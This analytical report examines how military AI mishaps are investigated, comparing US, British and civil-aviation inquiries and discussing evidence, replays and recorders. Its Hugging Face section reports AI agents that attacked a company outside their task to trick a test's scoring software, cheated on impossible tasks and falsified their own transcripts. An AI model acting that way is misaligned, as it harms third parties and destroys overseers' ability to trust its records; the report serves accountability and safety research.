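A safety investigation exists only to prevent another accident. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), last amended in 2019, lets investigators promise a witness confidentiality. An operator can then admit to ignoring a warning without creating evidence for a disciplinary hearing. Investigators must make the promise explicitly and may not offer it routinely. It covers only what the witness tells safety investigators, so the same statement to another inquiry has no protection. The investigators' conclusions and recommendations are also confidential.

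If a weapon or an information system contributed to a serious accident, the safety report must include a hazard analysis by the office that manages the system. This rule could cover planning software as well as drones. The office will know the system well, but it will be judging its own work.

The Air Force's accident investigation board writes the report that the public can read. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019), a senior commander appoints the board, which also gathers evidence for lawsuits, compensation claims and discipline. The board receives the factual part of the safety report but not the confidential part, and most members who see confidential material must leave. It must question witnesses again, this time without promising confidentiality, and form its own opinion of the cause. After a ground accident, such as one involving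 an armed robotic vehicle, the board gives no opinion on the cause unless Air Force lawyers authorise one.

A command investigation is more flexible. A commander orders it to establish the facts and can use the results for discipline, and the military decides how much to publish. The U.S. Army's (2016) revised rules allow a general who holds a command to order one after a death, the loss of an aircraft or damage of at least $2 million, unless the cause was friendly fire. Witnesses are not promised confidentiality, but a soldier suspected of an offence can refuse to answer questions.

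### Why the setting matters

The Department of Defense's mishap rules start with whether an event caused death, injury, illness or damage, and whether somebody intended the outcome. If somebody did, the event is "Not a Mishap" and the rules do not apply.

A fatal crash in training is the simplest case. If an armed drone kills a soldier during an exercise, the rules require both a safety investigation and a legal one. In the Air Force, the legal investigation is usually done by an accident investigation board. The requirements are weaker when only the drone is lost. An accident that destroys a crewed aircraft is automatically in the most serious class, but the loss of a drone weighing less than 1,320 pounds is not, unless the damage reaches $2 million.

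The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) goes further. If a commander knowingly sent a drone into conditions where losing it was an acceptable risk, its loss is not a reportable mishap. The safety office emails the Air Force's chief of safety the date, the place if known, a short description and the name of the person who accepted the risk. This exemption is sensible for cheap drones that commanders expect to lose, but it could also hide a software fault. If the same fault crashed 50 small drones, the Air Force might receive 50 short emails without investigating any of the crashes.

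After friendly fire, the combatant commander, who is usually in charge of all American forces in a region, must order a legal investigation. There must also be a safety investigation, normally by the service that suffered most of the losses. Its report goes to the combatant commander, who can propose changes to the causes it lists or its recommendations, even though the unit that fired may have been under that commander.

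The mishap rules exempt harm caused by direct enemy action. This is reasonable when a shell hits a trench, but the exemption also seems to cover harm from a missile that an air-defence system lets through because of a software fault. On a plain reading, the Patriot failure at Dhahran in 1991 would be exempt.

A mistaken strike on civilians is the hardest case to classify. The rules define a mishap as an unplanned event, and they include injuries to outsiders that the department's activities cause. A lawyer could argue that a strike on a school qualifies because nobody meant to hit a school. Another could reply that the outcome was intended because the missile hit the building the planners had chosen. The rules do not settle the argument, since they contain special procedures for friendly fire but none for civilians killed in combat. Aid workers count as victims of friendly fire only if they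 were accompanying or operating with American forces, so the drivers in the aid-truck scenario would not qualify. In practice, the armed forces examine mistaken strikes on civilians through command investigations, as they did after Minab, and through civilian-harm assessments.

### Civilian-harm assessments and the cuts since 2025

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin adopted the current assessment system in 2022, after the mistaken drone strike in Kabul and a series of New York Times articles on civilian deaths. According to ProPublica, about 200 people worked on it. Before an attack, they were supposed to map where civilians were and check the no-strike list. Afterwards, reports of harm would lead to an assessment or an investigation, and the lessons would go into training.

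In an assessment, staff judge whether an American attack more likely than not harmed civilians. They compare a report from residents, journalists or a monitoring group with strike logs, video and satellite images. This can establish where and when a weapon landed and roughly how many people died, but usually not why an officer approved the target or why software proposed it. Staff do not decide whether anyone broke the law. A finding of insufficient evidence is weak proof that nobody died. During the battle for Raqqa, Syria, military leaders "too often waved off reports of civilian casualties", according to a RAND study quoted by ProPublica.

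Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that Hegseth cut the programme against the advice of senior officers. Rose told Fadel and Bowman (2026), in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, that commanders were consulted on three options: cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping one small office near the Pentagon or closing the programme. He said all the commanders opposed the cuts.

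Sources differ on how many staff the programme originally had but roughly agree on how many were left. Fadel and Bowman report that the number fell from more than 150 to about two dozen. Former staff told ProPublica that around 90 percent of the programme had gone, which would leave about 20 people out of 200. Central Command's team shrank from ten to one, although the command later refilled a handful of posts for the war with Iran. By the end of August 2026, Hegseth had not signed a proposal to restore the programme's total staff to about 70.

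The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that officials had begun to wind down the civilian harm reduction programme before anyone made a formal decision about its future. Meetings had stopped and some funding had ended, even though federal law requires the policy and the centre that supports it. A year earlier, the department had asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the centre. According to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), Army Secretary Dan Driscoll blamed some of the disruption on reorganisation and denied that the Pentagon was abandoning the work.

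The cuts limit what the military can learn about its own mistakes. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon scrapped a database for records of civilian harm. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which covers the same investigation, adds that the remaining staff at the civilian protection centre may not investigate the Minab strike, and that Southern Command, which runs operations in Latin America, told Airwars it had no way to handle its casualty reports. The Pentagon acknowledges that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). That figure excludes the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. It is also hard to compare with earlier years, because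 a smaller staff will probably confirm fewer deaths.

It is less certain that the full programme would have saved the school at Minab. Former staff told ProPublica that they would have updated the no-strike list while planning a campaign against Iran. But the false record went uncorrected during the years when the programme was growing, and a correction would still have had to reach the targeting database.

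Truthout reports that service members use Maven and another AI program, AskSage, to assess where civilians are. This could save time for a small staff. But if Maven is used both to list targets and to describe the civilians near them, one outdated record could cause errors in both.

### The Port Shuaiba report

A recent Army inquiry shows how far a command's judgment can differ from the evidence it collects. On 1 March 2026, the day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killing six soldiers and wounding 35. Radar did not detect the drone, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that an AI system was at fault.

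U.S. Army Central, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East, opened the investigation. The inquiry ended in June, but the Army did not start briefing the families until mid-November, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The deputy commander of U.S. Army Central led the briefings. In December journalists obtained the report, which the Army had not published. It is nearly 400 pages long and heavily redacted, and it concludes that "every effort" was made to prevent injury and loss of life.

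Many of the soldiers' sworn statements contradict that conclusion. In accounts found by the Associated Press, several soldiers said they had tried to get a counter-drone system for the port, and one had heard that it was "not a priority". Another said that a request for overhead cover for the tin-roofed operations centre had been rejected. Soldiers had also seen small drones hovering over the port the night before the attack. The visible parts of the report recommend no discipline and no wider study.

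The investigators recorded the critical statements and kept them in the report, so the inquiry was not a simple cover-up. Their conclusion may also be easier to defend than it looks. The Associated Press notes that military inquiries set a high bar for finding "failures or misconduct", and that commanders' choices could have been reasonable despite turning out badly. Counter-drone equipment was scarce, and the redacted pages may explain who needed it more. But U.S. Army Central was judging decisions made within its own area of responsibility, and outsiders cannot check its reasoning. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who survived the attack, has asked Congress for an independent investigation.

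If AI software had missed the drone, the incident could have been investigated in much the same way. The exemption for enemy action would probably have meant that no safety investigation was required, and the command that had relied on the software could have investigated itself.

### British and civil-aviation inquiries

Britain has taken some investigations away from the commands involved. The Defence Accident Investigation Branch, a team of permanent investigators, belongs to the Defence Safety Authority, a regulator inside the Ministry of Defence. According to the authority's *DSA 01.4 Investigations*, the branch can send people anywhere in the world at short notice. Its initial report on an accident helps the authority's director general decide what kind of inquiry to open, if any.

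The most thorough kind is a service inquiry, which has a panel of three supported by permanent investigators and lawyers. Only the regulator's service inquiries are convened by someone outside a military chain of command. They look for lessons without assigning blame, and they can seek orders that compel civilians to give evidence, which could matter if an AI company's engineers were reluctant to talk. A simpler inquiry, sometimes carried out by one person, has no such power, and the ministry does not routinely publish the result.

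A service inquiry panel reports its first findings four to six weeks after it starts, and it can issue an interim report at any time if it finds a way to prevent another accident. The public version normally appears after about 15 months. The ministry can withhold reports on sensitive operations, and the director general and a panel of senior military figures must both endorse the findings. The branch is therefore independent of the command that had the accident, but not of the ministry. It is unclear how much the branch would do after a mistaken air strike, because the civilian deaths that the guidance lists as reasons for a service inquiry are mostly linked to military sites and activities, not to people in a target area.

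Civil aviation has the best-established international rules for investigating accidents. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can send representatives. Countries whose citizens died have fewer rights, but they can send an expert and receive the final report. The inquiry's purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

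These rules work poorly when the country leading the investigation also fired the missile. Flight 752 crashed in Iran, so Iran led the inquiry into an attack by its own forces. It controlled the wreckage, the witnesses and the military records. The flight recorders did not reach a French laboratory until July 2020, six months after the crash. In its final report in March 2021, Iran acknowledged that the missile battery had misidentified the airliner. But its civilian investigators depended on the armed forces for information about the launch, and Canada's analysts found important parts of the explanation unsupported.

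A country can also delegate the inquiry. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine handed the investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens. The Dutch Safety Board identified the type of warhead without controlling the crash site. But Annex 13 does not require a country to delegate, and it does not cover strikes on schools or lorries.

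### The duty to investigate, and what outsiders can find

The law of war requires states to investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces. The Department of Defense's *DOD Law of War Manual* (2015) describes how American policy applies this duty: commanders who learn of a possible violation must report it immediately, and the military must investigate it thoroughly. Contractors' employees, who could include a software engineer working beside a targeting team, must also report possible violations to the commander of the unit they accompany.

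The duty may not cover accidents, because an honest mistake is not necessarily a violation. A commander who decides early that a strike was a mistake may therefore see no reason to look further. But whether the mistake was reasonable often depends on facts that only an inquiry can find, such as whether officers ignored a warning. The treaties also do not require the investigators to come from outside the armed forces.

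International bodies can investigate without the attacker's help, as the UN-backed mission on Iran did after Minab, but they cannot force a government to hand over its records. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, created by a protocol to the Geneva Conventions, needs the consent of the governments concerned. Doctors Without Borders asked for the commission to investigate after an American gunship attacked its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, but the United States and Afghanistan never agreed. The American command investigated instead and published a redacted report about seven months after the attack.

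Open-source investigators work from videos, satellite images, weapon fragments and interviews, and they can work quickly. On 7 March 2026 President Trump said, without offering evidence, that Iran had carried out the Minab strike. The next day, according to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat announced that it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking beside the school. The United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. But a video from the street could not show what Maven displayed, which record it retrieved or who approved the target.

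| Inquiry | Who opens it | Main purpose | Witnesses | Publication | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US safety investigation | A senior commander | Prevent another accident | Investigators can promise confidentiality | Conclusions stay confidential | Repairs and new procedures |
| US Air Force accident board | A senior commander | Establish facts for the public and the courts | No confidentiality | A public report | Claims, lawsuits or discipline |
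| US command investigation | A commander, often from the command involved | Establish facts for the commander | No confidentiality, but suspects may stay silent | The military decides | Discipline or new orders |
| US civilian-harm assessment | The command concerned | Decide whether an attack harmed civilians | Usually no formal testimony | Often only a brief result | Payments or a fuller inquiry |
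| British service inquiry | The safety regulator or a military command | Learn lessons without blame | The panel can seek orders to compel civilians | Usually after about 15 months | Recommendations |
| Civil-aviation inquiry | The country where the aircraft crashed | Prevent another accident | The rules restrict release of statements | A final report | Recommendations |
| UN or private inquiry | A UN body, charity or news organisation | Establish facts and possible violations | Voluntary, sometimes anonymous | Usually public | Political pressure or evidence for a court |

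### The case for an independent body

The United States has no standing body dedicated to investigating accidents with military AI. Such a body could be modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, the civilian agency that investigates American air crashes. It would have its own staff and budget, the right to secure records, and a duty to report to someone outside the command involved.

The main argument for a permanent, independent investigative staff is that a command that relied on a faulty system has a reason to blame the operator, the enemy or bad luck, and a program office has a reason to defend its software. The report on Minab, for example, went to the command that had carried out the strike. A permanent staff could also compare accidents across the services and notice if two different weapons failed because of the same model.

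The need to protect secrets is a good reason to limit what such a body publishes, but not to leave the inquiry to the command. Armed forces would object that the body could expose secrets, and a published account of why a classifier mistook a bus for a launcher could help an enemy cause the same mistake. But investigators can hold security clearances, and under the British system the ministry can publish some reports in redacted form and withhold others. Even a secret report would be useful if it went to Congress and to other units with the same software.

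Finding experts is a harder problem, because few people understand both machine learning and air defence, and many of those who do work for the companies that build the systems. The Air Force does not allow contractors to be primary members of its safety boards. An independent body would need a similar rule, so it would have to question the developers while keeping them out of its decisions. The shortage of experts is also a reason to have a permanent staff, since a panel of officers who had never examined a trained model would have to learn how during the inquiry. The staff could maintain their skills between accidents by studying near misses.

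The objection based on command authority is strongest during a war. A commander whose drones have just hit friendly trucks must decide that night whether to ground the rest, and cannot wait 15 months for an inquiry. Commanders also remain responsible for discipline. But an independent inquiry need not replace the commander's own. The American military already runs separate safety and legal inquiries into the same accident. When an accident involves both civil and military aircraft, the NTSB's investigation takes priority over the military's safety investigation and has first claim on the evidence. Military members may not take part in the NTSB's decision on the probable cause. The NTSB led the inquiry after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. But that accident happened in the United States in peacetime, and investigators would have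 far less access to a battlefield.

The case for an independent investigation is strongest for strikes on civilians, where the mishap rules are unclear and the victims have the least influence over the inquiry. It is weaker for training crashes, which the existing safety system covers in more detail.

Congress has shown more interest in assessing military AI than in investigating its accidents. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to develop common methods for assessing AI models. The team's methods could help investigators, but this work does not require anyone to report accidents. A reporting requirement would be cheaper than a new agency and could be introduced first.

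Either reform would need a rule for deciding which accidents count. A good rule would require a report whenever an attack killed people nobody meant to harm and an AI system had helped to find, choose or strike the target. Investigators could then preserve the software and its records before anyone knew whether they mattered. If they had to wait for proof that AI was a cause, they would start too late. After the Minab strike, reports of over-reliance on Maven took months to appear.

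## How would investigators find the cause?

Investigators of a military AI mishap must first save the evidence, because some of it can disappear within hours. They then build a timeline, list the possible causes, rerun the software on the recorded inputs, change one factor at a time, and ask why the organisation failed to catch the fault. The law of war gives little guidance on these steps. As Just Security notes, it does not specify what evidence an inquiry must collect, although the International Committee of the Red Cross recommends that states use "all feasible means" to collect and preserve it.

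### Evidence to secure in the first days

| Evidence | What it can show | How investigators can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor recordings | What the system could have detected | New recordings overwrite old ones, or the weapon destroys its memory on impact |
| The exact model and software version | Whether the system repeats the error | An update replaces it |
| Settings | Which mode, area and thresholds people had chosen | The crew changes them, or a restart resets them |
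| Prompts, outputs and actions | What an agent received, wrote and did | Nobody switched on logging, or somebody deletes the logs to save space |
| The operator's display | What the operator could have known | Nobody recorded the screen |
| Messages and calls | Who knew what, and when | Chat programs delete old messages, or a radio call went unrecorded |
| Training and test records | Whether developers could have known of the fault | The developer claims trade secrets, or the military classifies them |
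| Interviews | What people believed and why they acted | Memories fade, or witnesses compare accounts |

The most urgent step is to stop anything that would change the system. Restarting or repairing a computer can erase the conditions that caused a failure. At Dhahran in 1991, the corrected Patriot software arrived the day after the Scud attack. Installing it would have erased the version that failed, unless someone had kept a copy. Restarting the battery would have reset its clock, and investigators would have needed another record of how long it had been running.

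Investigators need more than a version number to identify the software, because the label on a crew's screen depends on the trained model, the code that prepares the radar data, and the score an object needs before the system raises an alarm. They should copy all three and make a digital fingerprint of the copy, so that they can later prove nobody has altered it. With a language model, they also need the settings that control randomness, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If the model runs on a company's servers, the armed force may not have a copy.

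Investigators need a recording of the screen as well as a log of the system's data, because the operator may not have seen everything in the log. In 1988, Aegis had the correct altitude of Iran Air 655, but its display did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Similarly, a log might contain a score of 55 percent for a target that the operator saw only as a red symbol. If no recording exists, investigators can rebuild the display from the same software and ask the operator whether it matches what they remember. They should interview the operator first, since seeing the reconstruction may change the operator's memory.

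Some records exist but are secret, so investigators can't see them. If investigators can't force a developer to hand over a model, the developer might still let them send the model test inputs and record the outputs. That would be enough for a replay, but it would not show which examples the developer left out of training or whether its testers had seen the same error before.

### The timeline and the rival causes

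A timeline combines records from different clocks, and small differences between those clocks can make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose an air-defence crew calls its command centre, gets no answer, hangs up and fires five seconds later. If the battery's clock is eight seconds slow, the combined records will show the crew firing three seconds before it hung up. Investigators can correct this by finding an event that both systems recorded, such as a sharp turn by the aircraft. Errors can be much larger, as in the Danish army's report on the shooting at Borris, which was wrong by about ten minutes.

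Next, investigators list every cause that could explain the timeline, including ordinary ones such as the broken part that the board of inquiry found at Lohatla. For each one, they should write down what else they would expect to find if it were the cause.

Investigators could use records to narrow down the possible causes in the invented case of the airliner that a battery shot down at dawn. If the battery's radar was misaligned, its track of the airliner will differ from the track on civil radar. If an enemy sent false signals, other receivers in the area probably recorded them. If the crew selected the wrong mode, the settings log should show it. If the records rule out all three, the remaining possible causes are the recent update to the classifier and the airliner's faulty transponder, whose missing signal is one of the classifier's inputs.

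### Replaying the airliner accident

In a replay, investigators run the same software on the recorded inputs to see whether, and how often, it repeats the failure. A classifier usually gives the same answer to identical data, so they would learn no more from 200 identical runs than from one. They therefore make 200 slightly different copies of the recording, varying the radar noise and signal timing within the equipment's normal error.

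Investigators run all 200 copies through the new version, then repeat the test twice, changing one factor each time. The numbers here are invented.

| Classifier | Transponder signal | Replays in which it calls the airliner a missile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | Missing, as in the accident | 36 of 200 | 18% |
| Old version | Missing | 2 of 200 | 1% |
| New version | Restored | 4 of 200 | 2% |

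Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. With a 95 percent margin of error, the new version's rate without the signal is between about 13 and 24 percent. The upper limit is about 4 percent for the old version and 5 percent for the new version with the signal restored. The results of 2 and 4 are too close to show which remedy works better.

If the update alone had caused the error, restoring the signal would have made little difference. If the missing signal alone had caused it, the old version would have failed about as often as the new one. The results therefore point to two causes acting together. Going back to the old version removes 34 of the 36 errors, and restoring the signal removes 32. Assuming that neither change creates any new errors, the number that needed both causes is at least

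34 + 32 − 36 = 30

or 30 of the 36. This is also why it makes no sense to divide the blame into percentages. The update was necessary for 94 percent of the errors and the missing signal for 89 percent, and these add up to far more than 100.

Investigators should also run the old version with the signal restored. If it still fails about twice in 200, the missing signal hardly affected the old version, and the update made the classifier depend on the signal. The training records might explain how. The developers had added many recordings of low-flying missiles, which carry no transponders, and hardly any of airliners. If nearly every object without a signal in the new training data was a missile, the classifier could have learned to treat a missing signal as strong evidence of a missile. The developers could test this by adding recordings of airliners with the signal removed, retraining the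 classifier and repeating the replay.

The airliner's unusual route may have been a third cause. This is harder to test because there is no recording of the aircraft on the normal route at that moment. Investigators would have to simulate the radar returns, and an error in the simulation could affect the result.

The new version labelled the airliner correctly in 164 of the 200 replays. It could still be the cause, since it failed in the other 18 percent. A low failure rate can also mean that the replay leaves something out. If investigators had tested a freshly started Patriot on the Dhahran recordings, it would probably have tracked the Scud, because the clock error took many hours to build up. The 18 percent applies only to this flight, on this route, without its signal.

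The replays show why the screen displayed "missile", but not whether the crew would have held fire if it had displayed "unknown". The crew that shot down flight 752 in 2020 fired without any known help from machine learning. The missing signal may also have contributed in two ways, by misleading the classifier and by depriving the crew of a reason to doubt its label.

Investigators could test this by putting other crews in a simulator with the same display, the same minute to decide and a telephone that nobody answers. Half of them would see the missile label and half would see "unknown". If most crews fire only when they see the label, investigators should focus more on the software and procedures than on the individuals on duty. If few crews fire in either case, they should look more closely at what the original crew had been told and how tired it was. The evidence would still be imperfect,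 because crews in a simulator know that nobody will die and may expect a trick.

### Why the organisation let the fault through

The replay explains the label, but investigators would also examine the decision to install the update. They would ask which tests the update passed and whether any included an airliner without a transponder signal. They would also ask who chose those tests, whether anybody told the crews what had changed, why the command centre had no spare line and why the airport was open.

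Just Security argues that harm involving AI may be more likely to come from collective failures, such as poor training or insufficient testing, than from one person's misconduct. It adds that critics have often accused states of calling an incident an accident when the causes were systemic. An investigation that stopped at blaming the crew or the classifier would also overlook systemic causes.

Investigators could keep asking such questions until they reach the national budget, but it is sensible to stop at a decision that somebody has the power to change, such as a rule that no update goes into service without tests on civilian aircraft. They must also allow for hindsight. A warning that nobody acted on looks damning after an accident, so investigators should find out how many similar warnings the same people received and how many came to nothing.

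### What a model's own explanation is worth

If a language model recommended a target, an investigator could ask it why. It would probably give a fluent answer, but that answer would be newly generated text, not a record of the calculations behind the recommendation. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested explanations from GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both since replaced. They gave the models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. This made the models choose A more often on later questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may explain themselves more accurately, but an investigator can't tell whether an explanation is accurate by reading it alone.

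Text that a model writes before it acts is better evidence. Many language models write out a series of steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer or act. In the Hugging Face case, described below, these records contained open discussion of how to deceive the test's scoring software. But they are not a complete account of a model's calculations, and they could become less informative if training teaches a model to write only what its developers want to read.

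An image classifier produces no explanation in words, but engineers can map the parts of an image that the model attended to or that most affected its label. These maps can also mislead. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned values in image classifiers with random ones. Some mapping methods still produced almost the same maps, so their maps could not have depended much on what the classifiers had learned.

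Even an accurate map shows only where the important part of an image is, not why it matters. If the map highlights the roof of a lorry, the cause could be the roof's shape, colour or heat. Investigators can use the map to choose a test, such as altering the roof to see whether the label changes. Shaya ran a similar test, blanking out the vehicles in radar images to find out how much the background mattered.

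### The Watchkeeper inquiries

Britain has investigated several crashes of Watchkeeper, an unarmed surveillance drone built for the British Army by a team led by Thales. Public descriptions of its flight software do not mention machine learning. But the onboard computer has full control of the flying surfaces, and operators can only send it commands, so investigators have to work out both what the operators did and what the software did with its sensor data.

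Two Watchkeeper drones crashed after their software acted on false information about their situation. On 16 October 2014, one was about to land at West Wales Airport when its system wrongly registered that it had already landed. The drone pitched into the ground, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. The other crashed on 3 February 2017 after ice formed in its pitot head, a probe that measures airspeed. Janes reports that the ice eventually confused the flight-control systems and the drone stalled.

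A third drone crashed on 24 March 2017, and each of the 2017 accidents had its own inquiry. The orders that set up these inquiries are a good model for framing others. The order in the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) required the panel to find the cause of the February crash and any contributory factors. The panel also had to examine the limits on flying in bad weather and whether the manuals gave crews enough information to deal with an emergency. For the March crash, the order in the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) added the training of new crews to the subjects to examine. Both panels had to warn the head of the authority at once if they found a continuing danger.

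Both panels also had to look for similarities with two earlier losses, including the 2014 crash. Such comparisons can show that separate accidents have a common cause. However, their orders were "not to further investigate known issues". That saves time, but if a known problem contributes to another crash, the most important question may be why nobody had fixed it.

The authority's former director general, Lieutenant General Richard Felton, did address the wider causes. Janes quotes him criticising Thales and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". He also said they had not made the most of simulation or data, and that the system was disproportionately complex for the people who flew it. If the maker and the owner did not fully understand a conventional flight system, they would probably find a trained model even harder to understand.

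The inquiries were slow to reach the public. The panel for the February 2017 crash convened after 12 days and submitted its provisional report in April 2018, about 14 months after the accident. The ministry published the final version, the *Service Inquiry report into the Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle* (2019), a year later, on 11 April 2019. The report on the 2014 accident took 22 months, according to the government's page for the *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016). Another Watchkeeper crashed in June 2018, before the report on the 2017 crash was published. A member of the public had to ask for information about the 2018 accident, and the Ministry of Defence (2019) sent some, apparently with parts withheld. The army may still have learned from the accidents before the reports were published, since the panels could pass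 on urgent warnings, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The most detailed public investigation of AI agents so far concerns a civilian incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, published a separate 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

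The outside analysis is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files from an improvised message board the agents had used, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and chains of thought.

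They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked, so that they could trick it. Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks searched widely for ways to cheat.

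How much the investigators could learn depended on which records they received. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, they randomly sampled messages from the board and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. Most of the agents that had written messages about the attack were missing. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

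OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts that it had chosen with a simpler and broader search, some of which the investigators already had. This time they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and probably identified the agent behind six more. They learned only on this last visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to show a different command from the one that had run. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent.

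Wijk and colleagues found falsifications that were small tests and easy to spot, but could not rule out subtler ones. They also could not rule out that agents had altered the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the system that held it. Small parts of many transcripts were missing because the agents' computing environments had reset.

The investigators also couldn't replay the incident. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking away a dangerous model is reasonable, but it meant the investigators couldn't run the obvious experiment of giving the same agents only solvable tasks to see whether they still attacked anybody. The finding that impossible tasks contributed to the incident is therefore based on reading the transcripts.

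There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. It produced over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. For example, an agent had attached a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change in Hugging Face's code, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no specific lie in the analysis but were not confident they would have detected one. A military inquiry into a large group of agents would face the same problem, and it should at least use a different model from the one under investigation.

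The agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards worked or how good its own inquiry was, so the only full account of why the organisation let the incident happen is the company's. OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, 11 days before the events that led to the attack. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were using a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, the company shut down the affected system and preserved its storage. When it resumed hacking tests on 7 July, the managers responsible for detecting incidents did not yet know that the board existed or understand why it mattered.

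OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings, but Wijk and colleagues did not see CrowdStrike's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about wording and redaction.

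A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* called the investigation's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB. The criticism is fair about the scope, although OpenAI did widen the investigators' access when they asked for more data.

OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence and found that their separate inquiries were connected. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in on its own systems, and it had seen the same outside storage account. In the disabled-hospitals scenario, the cyber unit's secrecy would prevent such a comparison.

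### Recorders and incident analysis for AI agents

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor data and the machine's internal state. A military version would need to save the evidence that is hardest to reconstruct later: the software's fingerprint, the settings, the inputs, the outputs with their scores, and a copy of the operator's screen. A common clock would make a timeline much easier to build.

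The Hugging Face transcripts show why such a recorder should be outside the AI system's control. An agent that can change its own log can destroy the evidence of what it did, even if its only aim is a better score. The recorder should receive its data directly from the network and the sensors, and no one should be able to edit old entries.

Storage is a small problem for text. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words about four characters long. A transcript of five million tokens takes up about 20 megabytes, so 1,300 of them would need

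1,300 × 20 = 26,000 megabytes

or 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Video and raw radar data need far more space, and a recorder might keep them only for the minutes around each alarm or launch. A loitering munition is harder to equip because it destroys itself. It could transmit its last picture, label and score before impact, but jamming may block the transmission. An army could also give recorders that survive an impact to a few munitions in each group, which would help if they all shared the same fault.

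Armed forces have had reasons to refuse recorders, such as the American fear in 1991 that recorders would shut Patriot batteries down. An enemy who captures a recorder could also learn how the weapon identifies targets. Encryption reduces this risk but does not remove it. A recorder is also of little use if nobody examines its data until people have died.

In 2025 Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan divided the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups: factors in the system itself, such as its training data; factors in its surroundings, such as a hostile instruction hidden in a web page; and errors in handling the task, such as misunderstanding a request. They recommended that developers keep activity logs, technical documentation and details of the agent's tools, and share them with investigators. This classification of causes would suit the hospital scenario,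 in which an agent could have left its permitted networks because of its training, a false instruction or a badly written list.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) sorts incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and how much it did to hide this. These ratings make it easier to see whether incidents are becoming more serious over time. They do not measure harm, so an agent that killed patients because it misunderstood its orders would score low on both.

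METR has also suggested that investigators should ask whether an incident belongs to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. All three questions were outside the agreed scope of the Hugging Face analysis. To test what the agents would have done in other circumstances, investigators need a working copy of the model and a safe place to run it, so an armed force would have to arrange both before an accident.

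## Could anyone be held responsible?

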